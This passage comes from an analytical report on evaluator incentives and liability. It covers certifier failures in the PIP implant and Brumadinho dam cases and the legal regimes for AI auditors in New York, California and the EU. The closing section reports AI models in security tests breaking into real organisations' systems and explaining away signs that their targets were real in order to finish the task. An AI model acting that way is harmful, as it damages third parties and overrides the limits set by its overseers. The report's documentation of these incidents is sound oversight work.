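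A German patient's claim reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. They did have to act if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court accepted that certification exists to protect patients but left each country to decide when a certifier should compensate them, and the patient lost the case.

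A French commercial court held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that judgment in 2015, and France's highest civil court set aside the reversal in 2018. In 2021, eleven years after inspectors exposed the fraud, a Paris appeal court found that the certifier had been negligent.

In 2017, one French court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay about €60 million to some 20,000 women, though appeals followed. That is about 2% of the group's 2025 revenue, which grew by 9.7% to €2.98 billion (TÜV Rheinland, *2025 Annual Results*, 2026). Any business it lost over the implants did not prevent it from growing that year, but the group total could hide a loss of clients among implant makers.

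In the meantime, the EU told certifiers to make unannounced visits to manufacturers, and a 2017 law requires at least one every five years. PIP had exploited advance notice of visits, and the new rules addressed that weakness more directly than damages could. A certifier that pays compensation may still announce its visits if its competitors do, because manufacturers prefer notice.

### TÜV SÜD and the Brumadinho dam

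On January 25, 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Minas Gerais, Brazil. The mud killed 272 people, including two unborn children. The mine's offices and canteen stood directly below the dam, according to ECCHR's *Dammbruch von Brumadinho* (2026), a factsheet from a human rights organisation that helped bring a criminal complaint over the disaster. The mining company Vale owned the dam, and TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had declared it stable in June and September 2018.

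Vale needed that declaration because a mine had to submit one from a specialist auditor twice a year or stop operating the dam, according to Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026). A negative declaration would also have triggered the dam's emergency plan.

The main dispute is about a safety factor, the ratio of the forces holding a dam in place to the forces pushing it towards failure. At 1.0 the two are equal. The subsidiary calculated a factor of 1.6 for ordinary conditions, above the required 1.5. For liquefaction, in which wet waste suddenly loses its strength and flows, it calculated 1.09. The Brazilian standard set no minimum for liquefaction and left the judgement to the auditor.

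CGU's *Nota Técnica nº 2449/2024* (2024) sets out the case against TÜV SÜD's subsidiary. The CGU, Brazil's federal comptroller general, can penalise companies for obstructing regulators. Its investigators found that engineers in Brazil and abroad normally required a safety factor of at least 1.3, and that the subsidiary had itself described 1.3 as the accepted figure but settled on a minimum of 1.05 for this dam. An engineer at another firm, Potamos, told police that the man who signed the declarations had said he had to lower the minimum or the dam would not pass. The subsidiary disputes this account.

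Its best defence is that it could have passed the dam more easily by copying earlier auditors' more generous assumptions about the strength of the waste, which would have let it report a safety factor above 1.3. The investigators accepted that its assumptions were more cautious, but they thought such a low result should have led it to refuse to pass the dam. Both points can be right, because the engineers may have done the calculation honestly and then changed the pass mark when they saw the answer.

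The subsidiary also pointed to 17 safety recommendations it had given Vale. The investigators replied that a company has little reason to follow its auditor's advice once it has its certificate, and that the subsidiary itself admitted Vale had not followed the advice.

The CGU concluded that the declarations were fraudulent and that the engineers had given in to pressure from Vale. The CGU is an administrative body, not a court, and it relied mostly on circumstantial evidence.

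### The alleged threat to TÜV SÜD's business

ECCHR reports that several other firms had refused to certify the dam over safety problems. It also cites internal emails suggesting that TÜV SÜD's Brazilian staff feared losing Vale's business if they refused too. State prosecutors allege that the staff and a German manager knew the dam was unstable, according to Último Segundo. TÜV SÜD denies responsibility and told the news site TNOnline that the declarations were legitimate and met legal and technical standards (*Tribunal de Munique realiza audiências em processo contra TÜV SÜD*).

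If the allegations are true, fear of losing a client made the evaluation worse. The firms that refused to sign presumably gave up the fee, and Vale found another auditor. Their refusals would have protected the people below the dam only if Vale had found no auditor willing to sign, or if the regulator had learned of the refusals and acted.

### A fine of 18,000 reais

In November 2023 the CGU fined the subsidiary R$18,210.51, or about €3,000. The law allows fines of 0.1% to 20% of a company's annual revenue. According to the CGU's *Despacho DIREP*, officials added 1 percentage point for aggravating factors and subtracted 1.5 for mitigating ones, which left a rate below zero. They therefore applied the legal minimum of 0.1% to the subsidiary's 2019 revenue of R$18.2 million.

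The original estimate was R$22.7 million, according to Mercado&Consumo, more than the subsidiary earned in a year. The fine shrank largely because the CGU's lawyers found too little evidence that a related TÜV SÜD company had taken part, so they excluded its revenue from the calculation. Without that revenue, the maximum fine, at a rate of 20%, would have been R$3.6 million. A multinational evaluator can keep such fines small by doing its riskiest work through a small local company.

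According to the CGU's *Nota Técnica 2894/2022* (2022), the agency fined the client, Vale, R$86.3 million. That was roughly 4,700 times the auditor's fine. Brasil de Fato reported that Brazil's Superior Court of Justice upheld Vale's fine. TÜV SÜD's subsidiary filed a challenge that suspended its own fine, and in November 2024 CGU staff recommended rejecting the challenge.

The CGU's legal approach was more promising than the fine. It accused the subsidiary of misleading the regulator, and its investigators argued that the offence would have been the same if the dam had held. Under such a rule, a regulator need not wait for a disaster or prove what caused it, which could greatly raise the chance of a penalty. But the CGU opened its proceedings only after the collapse.

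Losing the right to work harmed the subsidiary much more. Por Dentro de Minas reported that a judge suspended its dam safety reviews, inspections and risk analyses, and its certification of environmental management systems. The subsidiary later told the CGU that it had stopped offering engineering consultancy.

The rest of the group kept growing. TÜV SÜD's *Geschäftsbericht 2025* shows revenue rising by 36% between 2021 and 2025, to €3.64 billion. These figures start two years after the collapse, so they can't show whether clients left at first, but they make a lasting boycott unlikely.

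### The courts in late 2026

By early December 2026, no court had decided whether TÜV SÜD was liable for the deaths. State prosecutors in Brazil charged Vale, TÜV SÜD and 16 people in February 2020. The Superior Court of Justice then ruled that the charges belonged in federal court, so the case had to start again, according to Brito and Boadle's *Brazil superior court rejects Brumadinho indictments on procedural grounds*. Hearings began in February 2026. The court planned 76, running until May 2027, and could then send the defendants to a jury, according to Folhapress' *Justiça rejeita habeas corpus e mantém ação penal contra 4 réus* (2026).

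Three TÜV SÜD engineers and one from Vale tried to get the criminal case dismissed, arguing that the charges no longer matched the evidence because a federal police study had found that drilling and injecting water into the dam caused the collapse. The Superior Court of Justice unanimously refused in June, leaving the technical dispute for the trial, according to Gazeta's *STJ mantém ações contra funcionários por rompimento da barragem em Brumadinho*.

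The German criminal investigation may exceed the time limit, which is ten years from the alleged offence. Five relatives of victims filed a complaint in October 2019, together with ECCHR and the charity Misereor, but by May 2026 prosecutors had not decided whether to bring charges. German media found that prosecutors did not collect evidence at TÜV SÜD's headquarters until 2024, according to Folhapress' *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026). Prosecutors attributed the delay to the size of the case and the difficulty of obtaining and translating Brazilian documents.

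The largest threat to TÜV SÜD is a civil lawsuit in Munich, in which 1,456 relatives and survivors and two municipalities are seeking more than €600 million. Parents, children and partners of the dead each want about €680,000, according to their lawyers, Pogust Goodhead, in *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026). The court is applying Brazilian law. On December 2 it began hearing engineers who worked on the assessment, and a technical expert will advise it on whether a safety factor of 1.09 was enough.

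The claimants also have to connect the certificate to the deaths. They argue that refusing to certify the dam would have led to evacuations, warnings and limits on the mine's operations. TÜV SÜD replies that nobody has conclusively shown such a connection, and that government inspectors raised no safety concerns two months before the collapse. The claimants' argument does not depend on what triggered the collapse, since an evacuation would have saved lives whatever the cause.

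A full award would equal about four years of the group's profits at the 2025 level and nearly 200 times the Brazilian subsidiary's 2019 revenue. The subsidiary could not pay it, so the families could collect it only from the German parent, which says it had no part in issuing the declarations.

Último Segundo expects a ruling in 2027, eight years after the collapse. At the 10% discount rate from the earlier invented example, a firm would value a payment due in eight years at less than half its amount. It would reduce that value much further because a risky dam might never fail.

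Minas Gerais tightened its dam laws after the disaster, but ECCHR sees no guarantee that safety standards in Brazilian mining have fundamentally improved. A fair test would compare how often auditors refused to certify similar dams before and after 2019, and have other engineers repeat a sample of the auditors' calculations.

### Clients who want leniency

Losing work is a credible threat only if the client wants accuracy, can replace the evaluator, and can recognise poor work. Vale and PIP needed certificates to stay in business. The people who lived below Vale's dam or received PIP's implants needed those certificates to be accurate, but they had not hired the certifiers and could not dismiss them.

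A client who wants leniency may have no reason to punish an evaluator for a false report, and dismissing the evaluator could draw attention to the client's own part in it. Other clients may even take a scandal as a sign that the evaluator will be lenient with them too.

Clients that want a lenient audit will still leave if the evaluator's signature loses its value, because they also want investors to believe the audit. By the spring of 2002, Andersen's name had become a liability. But a certificate that a client needs only to satisfy the law remains useful as long as the regulator accepts it, whatever the public thinks of the evaluator. For evaluators like the two TÜV companies, the regulator's power to withdraw recognition is therefore a more credible threat than customers' disapproval.

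A client may want accurate work but want something else more. OPM gained nothing from incomplete background checks, but government departments were waiting for staff who could not start work without a clearance. ICE faced a similar conflict when it needed detention beds.

### Too few competitors

A firm is harder to close when it has fewer competitors. If a regulator closes one of twenty equal firms, each of the others has to take on about 5% more work. If it closes one of four, each of the others has to take on a third more. They would need to hire and train people quickly, and the most likely recruits would be the staff of the closed firm.

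Large companies have even fewer auditors to choose from than this suggests, because an auditor generally can't audit a company for which it also does certain kinds of consulting. A company that uses two of the other three large firms as consultants may have only one realistic replacement for its auditor. A firm that knows this has little reason to fear a regulator's threat to close it.

The EU has also had too few certifiers for medical devices. A stricter law made them reapply for authorisation and re-examine products already on sale. They could not do all the work in time, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines, partly to prevent shortages of devices. Withdrawing a certifier's authorisation during that period would have made the shortage of certifiers worse.

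A temporary ban on new clients is easier to carry out than a full ban because existing clients do not have to find another auditor. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator banned EY's German firm from taking on new audits of listed companies and certain other large businesses for two years. The ban was a response to EY's audits of Wirecard, a payments company that had reported €1.9 billion in cash that probably never existed. The regulator could impose the ban without disrupting the market, and EY lost future income that it could not recover by raising its fees.

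A government that buys evaluations can also avoid depending on one firm by dividing the work between several contractors and requiring each to be able to expand at short notice. This costs more, because each contractor needs its own managers and some spare staff. Dividing the work would have made USIS easier to replace and let the agency compare the contractors' work on similar cases.

### Buyers who can't see quality

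A buyer that learns about poor work only from disasters will punish evaluators too rarely to influence their daily decisions. OPM could have checked a sample of files every month for missing reviews. It would then have found the skipped reviews much sooner, while it still had time to move work gradually to other contractors.

Checking a dam certificate takes more expertise, but the regulator would not need to repeat every calculation. It could have required auditors to report the lowest safety factor they found and explain any unusual minimum they accepted. It could then have seen, before the collapse, a factor of 1.09 against a normal minimum of 1.3. If mining companies had also had to disclose every auditor that declined to certify a dam, they would have found it harder to keep looking until one agreed.

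## What AI evaluators can lose under present contracts and laws

Few laws yet let a government fine someone for evaluating an AI system badly. AI developers usually decide which outsiders may test their systems, so an evaluator has more to fear from offending a developer than from a regulator or a court. An evaluator can offend a developer by being too strict, much as an emissions station can lose a customer by failing his car.

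### Who evaluates AI systems

Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit, Fathom, campaigns for laws on AI verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). One of the best known is METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI models can do without human help. METR takes no fees from AI companies, but they give it free computing power and access to unreleased models. It has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

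Non-profit evaluators also need donors. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' main association, have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations, and staff who move between the evaluators and the industry.

Commercial evaluators include Irregular, a security company that tests whether models can break into computer systems, and the consulting firm Accenture, which agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with access like an employee's. Accenture already had a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to other businesses, so it could lose more than the evaluation work if it wrote an unwelcome report. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that a small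 evaluator can come to depend on a single AI company, and that staff who once worked for a developer may still own its shares.

Governments run their own testing institutes, and nine countries and the European Union belong to a network that develops shared methods (NAAIMES, 2026). These institutes have no fee to lose, but they still need developers to cooperate. For example, the American and British institutes test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

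The American institute, CAISI, found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought nobody could exploit them. It kept working and combined the flaws with another kind of attack, and the combination succeeded about half the time. If CAISI had stopped at its first conclusion, readers of its findings could not have told how much it had missed.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

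Evaluators test a model by giving it questions or tasks and analysing what it does. They audit a company by examining its records, staff and controls, often to see whether it follows its own safety rules. SecureBio, a non-profit, tested what OpenAI's Astra model could do in biology. Apollo Research will do both kinds of work in its four-month assessment of OpenAI, testing whether models secretly work against their developers and studying training records and the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its models.

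Developers want outside assessments to confirm their own results, add an independent method and supply expertise they lack, according to *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. An evaluator hired for its expertise may have no duty to judge whether the model is safe to release.

A test is easier to check than an audit. A second evaluator can repeat a test if the developer has kept the same version of the model and the first evaluator has saved the test settings, but it can't repeat an interview with an engineer who now knows what the auditor is looking for. Tests and audits also support different conclusions. A company can follow every procedure it has published and still release a dangerous model, so a disaster would not by itself show that its auditor was careless.

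### Access and time

A developer controls how much time an evaluator has and what the evaluator can see. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its work and agreed to test Astra in five business days, but got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, says 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that developers often give only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

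If SecureBio had missed something important in those four days, a claimant would have had to show what a competent evaluator could have found in the same time. The four-hour audit of Jensen Farms raised the same difficulty. SecureBio could also have pointed out that it had disclosed the short deadline. A fine would not have given it more time. An evaluator that expected a fine could refuse such terms, but the developer might then hire another that accepted them.

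OpenAI gave outsiders more access in November 2026 through agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four can see some of what OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and saved versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would have access like an employee's. The blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but concluded that they fell short of that promise.

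Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluation team and chooses which employees they may interview. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or the need to protect intellectual property. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

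A developer has good reasons to restrict evaluators' access before a model is released, since a leak could help criminals or competitors. But each restriction gives a careless evaluator an excuse. If Apollo missed a problem, it could say that OpenAI had not let it speak to the right engineer, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise.

### What evaluators may publish

Apollo has described its publication terms in unusual detail, and thezvi quotes them. Apollo will publish two reports, each setting out its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not answer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

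A stricter rule applies to what OpenAI's employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

These terms would make it harder to soften a report secretly, as PwC allegedly did for the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi. Readers of Apollo's reports should at least learn when something has been removed. But they won't be able to tell whether Apollo agreed to a removal too readily, and Apollo has a reason to agree if it hopes to do another assessment.

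Under one of the other agreements, Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish its findings. For other evaluations, readers may see only a short passage in a system card, the report a developer issues with a new model. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that transparency in the field is "quite poor overall".

Secrecy also makes careless work less likely to be discovered. Another evaluator can't repeat a test without knowing which questions the first one asked and which version of the model it tested. Some details need to stay private, because a published test of biological knowledge might help someone misuse the model, and developers could train later models on the questions. A government institute could still check the work in confidence.

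### Conflicts of interest and AEF-1

Under AEF-1, evaluators disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest by answering a list of questions. The standard also requires that the developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. AEF-1 is voluntary, so an evaluator that breaks it does not face a fine, though it may damage its reputation.

Bak-Coleman mainly complains that the questions are too narrow. One covers only whether evaluators work for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation, so someone who left the developer last month or is negotiating for a job there can truthfully answer no. He cites METR's assessment of Anthropic before its stock market listing, in which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer for simultaneous employment was still "No".

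That example is less damning because Bak-Coleman's evidence is a link to METR's own disclosures page. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which could cover a job offer even though the specific question does not. Still, evaluators can overlook a general duty more easily than a direct question. Disclosure also doesn't remove a conflict, since an evaluator who hopes to join Anthropic has the same reason to please it after telling readers about the job talks.

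Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose a stake held by a competitor of the company it assesses, but does not expressly bar the competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and a competitor that did have influence over an evaluator might prefer a harsh report to a lenient one.

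In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* set out stricter terms for evaluators who work inside a developer. These evaluators should keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic would break the rule on other business if promoting Anthropic's tools counts as significant business.

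None of these conditions removes the fear of not being invited back. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, as reported in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, has heard the same from evaluators. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she asks what they avoid saying to keep their access and contracts. METR's case shows that refusing fees does not make an evaluator independent if it needs something else from the developer.

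### Liability caps and indemnities

Business contracts often cap what one party can claim from the other, commonly at the fee or a multiple of it. In an indemnity, one party promises to pay the other's costs if an outsider sues. Either clause can change an evaluator's incentive to be careful.

In the earlier hypothetical example, skipping tests adds 2 percentage points to a firm's chance of a penalty five years later. If the firm's contract capped damages at its $500,000 fee, skipping the tests would add only about $6,200 in today's money to its expected losses from a client lawsuit. If an honest but critical report raised the chance of losing next year's $500,000 contract by 10 percentage points, the firm would lose about $45,000 in expected fees, roughly seven times as much. If an evaluator charges no fee, a cap tied to the fee would leave the developer with nothing to claim.

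A liability cap normally binds only the companies that signed the contract. People harmed by an AI system could still try to sue the evaluator under the rule that allowed the cantaloupe lawsuit in Indiana to proceed. But that rule covers physical harm, and an AI system that breaks into a company's computers may cause only financial losses. If the developer has agreed to indemnify the evaluator, it would also pay the evaluator's share of any award, unless the contract excludes serious carelessness.

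Developers and evaluators usually keep their full contracts confidential, so outsiders generally can't tell how common liability caps are, who indemnifies whom, or whether evaluators must carry insurance. They also can't tell whether a developer has ever dropped an evaluator for being too strict. Publishing the liability clauses would answer some of these questions without revealing anything about the models.

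### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City has enforced an AI audit rule, Local Law 144, since July 2023. It applies to software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

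The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 50, or 0.6. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish this result and keep using the tool, though the employer may be breaking other discrimination laws. The audit also doesn't test whether the tool picks good employees. An auditor can do everything the law requires and still leave the more important questions unanswered, as happened with the Jensen Farms checklist.

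The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without an audit counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe more than $500,000. But the city relies heavily on complaints to find violations, and applicants rarely know when software has rejected them.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Many of the others may have been complying with the law, which covers only tools that play a large part in the decision and lets employers judge whether theirs do. The New York State Comptroller's audit of the law's enforcement, published in December 2025, is stronger evidence of neglect. The city had received two complaints in about two years. Its officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's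 staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

The law sets no fine for auditors. If an auditor has a financial interest in the employer or the software vendor, it is not independent, so the employer lacks a valid audit and can be fined. The auditor risks only a claim from its client or the loss of future work, and a client that wanted a clean result has little reason to make such a claim.

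Compulsory audits may also encourage minimal effort. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do only what they must when an assessment exists just to satisfy a law. New York's rule makes this easy because it requires a few ratios and offers no reward for investigating further.

### California's register of auditors

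California has gone further than New York by regulating auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of auditors, and SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organisations", or IVOs. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

From January 1, 2029, anyone who offers, sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" in California must be registered, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That probably includes an audit of whether a developer follows the safety framework that California already requires it to publish, but not a voluntary test of whether its model can write malicious code. Much of what METR, SecureBio and Irregular do may therefore fall outside the law.

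Registered auditors must avoid any interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, but they can accept reasonable pay from the company they audit. They can't audit their own work or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the same subject at that company in the previous 12 months.

AB 1405 is stricter than AEF-1's employment question in one respect, because it bars individual auditors from negotiating for a job with the company during the audit. If METR's assessment had been a covered audit, the evaluator in talks with Anthropic would have had to stop negotiating or leave the team. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the final law lets them accept one the day after they finish.

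AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the company a signed report that describes the results, the evidence and any important gaps in access. The auditor must also keep the supporting documents for ten years, which should help an investigator who suspects that someone invented the tests. But AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report, and keeping a report private can protect the auditor from lawsuits, as it helped protect Primus Labs in one of the cantaloupe cases.

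Under California's AB 1405, the Government Operations Agency may investigate reported violations. If it finds one, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General, but it must first give the auditor notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. Cases against licensed accountants go to their professional board instead. AB 1405 sets no fine. The Attorney General might be able to use California's general law against unfair business practices, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, but that would be a small sum for a single bad audit.

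Removal from the register would be a serious penalty for a firm that depends on these audits for its income. But violations would be hard to detect, because AB 1405 does not provide for routine inspections or back-checks. A company that received a lenient report is unlikely to complain about it, so most useful complaints would have to come from the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects if they report violations.

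### Independent verification organisations

An IVO is an AI auditor that the agency has recognised as an expert in assessing risk. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), it may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the company can still rehire the IVO because it liked its last report.

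SB 813 takes effect on January 1, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. The agency then has to write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. It must consider failures to follow proper standards, false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and weak cybersecurity. It must also consider any conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's competence, a standard broad enough to cover careless work that broke no specific rule.

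The only sanction for an IVO is losing its designation, and it could apparently keep working as an auditor if it stayed on the register. How strongly that sanction deters poor work depends on how much more developers value an IVO than an ordinary registered auditor, which nobody can know until IVOs exist.

### How an audit affects the developer's liability

SB 813 gives developers one legal reason to hire an auditor. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A law firm's summary (Mondaq, 2026) calls the exact meaning unclear but suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

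A developer could use a favourable audit to show that it had taken reasonable care. An injured person could reply that the audit was shallow, or use a critical audit to show that the developer had ignored a warning. SB 813 therefore makes a favourable report more valuable to the client, which increases the pressure on auditors to provide one. But it also gives an injured person's lawyers and experts a reason to examine how the auditor worked, which might expose carelessness that would otherwise go unnoticed.

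An earlier version of the bill would have shielded developers from injury lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body, according to Weil (2026) in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. He objected that such a shield replaces a developer's broad reason to reduce risk with a narrow reason to do whatever earns the shield. Weil wrote in July that the bill had failed, but legislators approved a version without the shield on August 30. His objection therefore applies much less to the law that Newsom signed.

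Connecticut has also chosen partial protection. A pilot scheme that became law in spring 2026 lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs. According to Weil, their certification would help a company in court but not shield it completely. As in California, developers would typically choose and pay the certifier.

### Newsom's order and its expert group

On September 18, Newsom ordered the agency to work faster. It must publish the criteria and procedures for IVOs by May 1, 2027, and complete key work on the register by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). In the same order, he created a group of experts and asked them whether to require IVOs inside leading developers' laboratories and whether an IVO's standards should govern how developers' safety reports are checked, according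 to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

The group's recommendations, which Newsom released on November 18, include mandatory independent testing during a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The group also wants the state to license auditors, with the power to revoke licences from those that lack independence or expertise, and to consider assigning auditors itself. The main changes would need new legislation, and legislators could not introduce bills until they returned on December 7.

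### Congress and the White House

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. The IVOs would audit how developers manage risk and report their findings to federal overseers, even if the client disliked them. Weil notes that developers would still typically choose and pay their auditors. The bill has supporters in both parties, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote in September.

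That month, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary and imposes no penalty on careless evaluators or the companies that hire them. It may still create more work for evaluators. OpenAI said its November agreements supported its commitments under the accord.

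### Notified bodies in the European Union

The EU's AI Act does allow regulators to fine an evaluator. Under the Act, notified bodies, the same kind of private certifier that approved PIP's breast implants, assess certain "high-risk" AI systems. These include some AI in medical devices and other regulated products, and some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. Developers of most other high-risk systems assess their own systems.

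A notified body must be independent of the developer and competent to do the work. It must also carry liability insurance unless its government accepts the liability. If it breaks its duties, regulators can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. National authorities can also restrict, suspend or withdraw its right to certify.

For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a certifier with revenue of €5 million would face a fine of at most €150,000. It might save more than that by skimping on a year's assessments. A multinational could also face a low maximum if regulators counted only the revenue of a small local subsidiary, as Brazil's comptroller did with TÜV SÜD. Losing the right to certify would hurt both kinds of firm far more than these fines.

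Notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models such as Astra or Claude under the Act. NPR reports that the EU recommends but does not require outside evaluators for these models. A firm that tests one carelessly therefore does not risk the €15 million fine.

### The penalties compared

The table includes California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

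| Rule | Who can be penalised | For what | Maximum penalty | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Using a hiring tool without a recent bias audit, or without the required notices | $500 for a first violation, $1,500 for each later one | Yes, enforced since July 2023 |
| California SB 53 | Large AI developers | Breaking their own safety frameworks, or making false statements about serious risks | $1 million per violation | Yes, since January 2026 |
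| California AB 1405 | Registered AI auditors | Breaking rules on independence, reports or records | Removal from the register; no fine set | Enacted; registration compulsory from January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | IVOs | Poor standards, false statements, conflicts of interest or incompetence | Loss of designation; no fine set | Takes effect January 2027; procedures due by May 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Notified bodies | Breaking duties on independence, competence or how they assess systems | €15 million or 3% of revenue | Yes, but most duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect |
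| White House accord | Nobody | Not applicable | None | Voluntary, signed September 2026 |

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking the developer's own safety framework, but AB 1405 sets no fine for an auditor who wrongly reports that the developer followed that framework. Kraakman's argument for penalising gatekeepers is strongest when the client can't do business without the auditor's signature, so it gives weaker support for adding a fine in California, where a developer can release a model without hiring an auditor. If auditors faced heavy fines while audits remained optional, some might stop offering audits, and developers would not have to find replacements.

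## Which failures in AI evaluation a penalty could reach

If California did fine careless AI auditors, it would have to prove their carelessness. Establishing what an auditor did would be easier than with food or company accounts, because most AI tests run on computers that can record every step. Judging whether that work was careless would be harder than in those fields, because experts do not yet agree on what a careful test of a new model involves.

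### Skipped tests

Skipping a test would be the easiest of the four kinds of poor work to prove. An evaluator usually tests an unreleased model by sending it thousands of tasks over a connection that the developer controls, so the developer can count them. If the evaluator reported 5,000 attempts but the developer had logged 200, a regulator could see that something was wrong without any expertise in AI.

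Someone still has to compare the two numbers, and a developer has little reason to do so when the report is favourable. A regulator would therefore need the right to see both companies' logs. Even then, the regulator would struggle to detect a faked audit of a company's procedures, because an interview leaves fewer records than 5,000 computer runs.

### Tests that reached real companies

The best-documented failures of contracted AI evaluation so far occurred in tests that the security company Irregular ran in 2026. A model played an attacker and searched for hidden information on a simulated network. The model was told it had no internet access, but the connection was open. In one scenario, Irregular had also given the fictional target the same name as a real website. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered the systems of real organisations.

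*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six test runs in which a model had entered the systems of three organisations. The earliest was in April, and nobody noticed for about three months. Anthropic found the six runs by searching 141,006 of its own test runs, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 of a separate incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not detected anything either.

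Irregular told the other developers in late July, but the public learned of the four companies' cases one at a time over seven weeks. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that what had looked like four laboratories losing control of four models was largely one supplier's mistake. In early August, Irregular would not say whether the flaw had affected any other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google confirmed its case in September.

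### Who took responsibility

Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular. It said either company could have checked the connection beforehand or read the logs more thoroughly, and that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also put some of the blame on the models, for explaining away signs that their targets were real and for being willing to do harm to finish a task.

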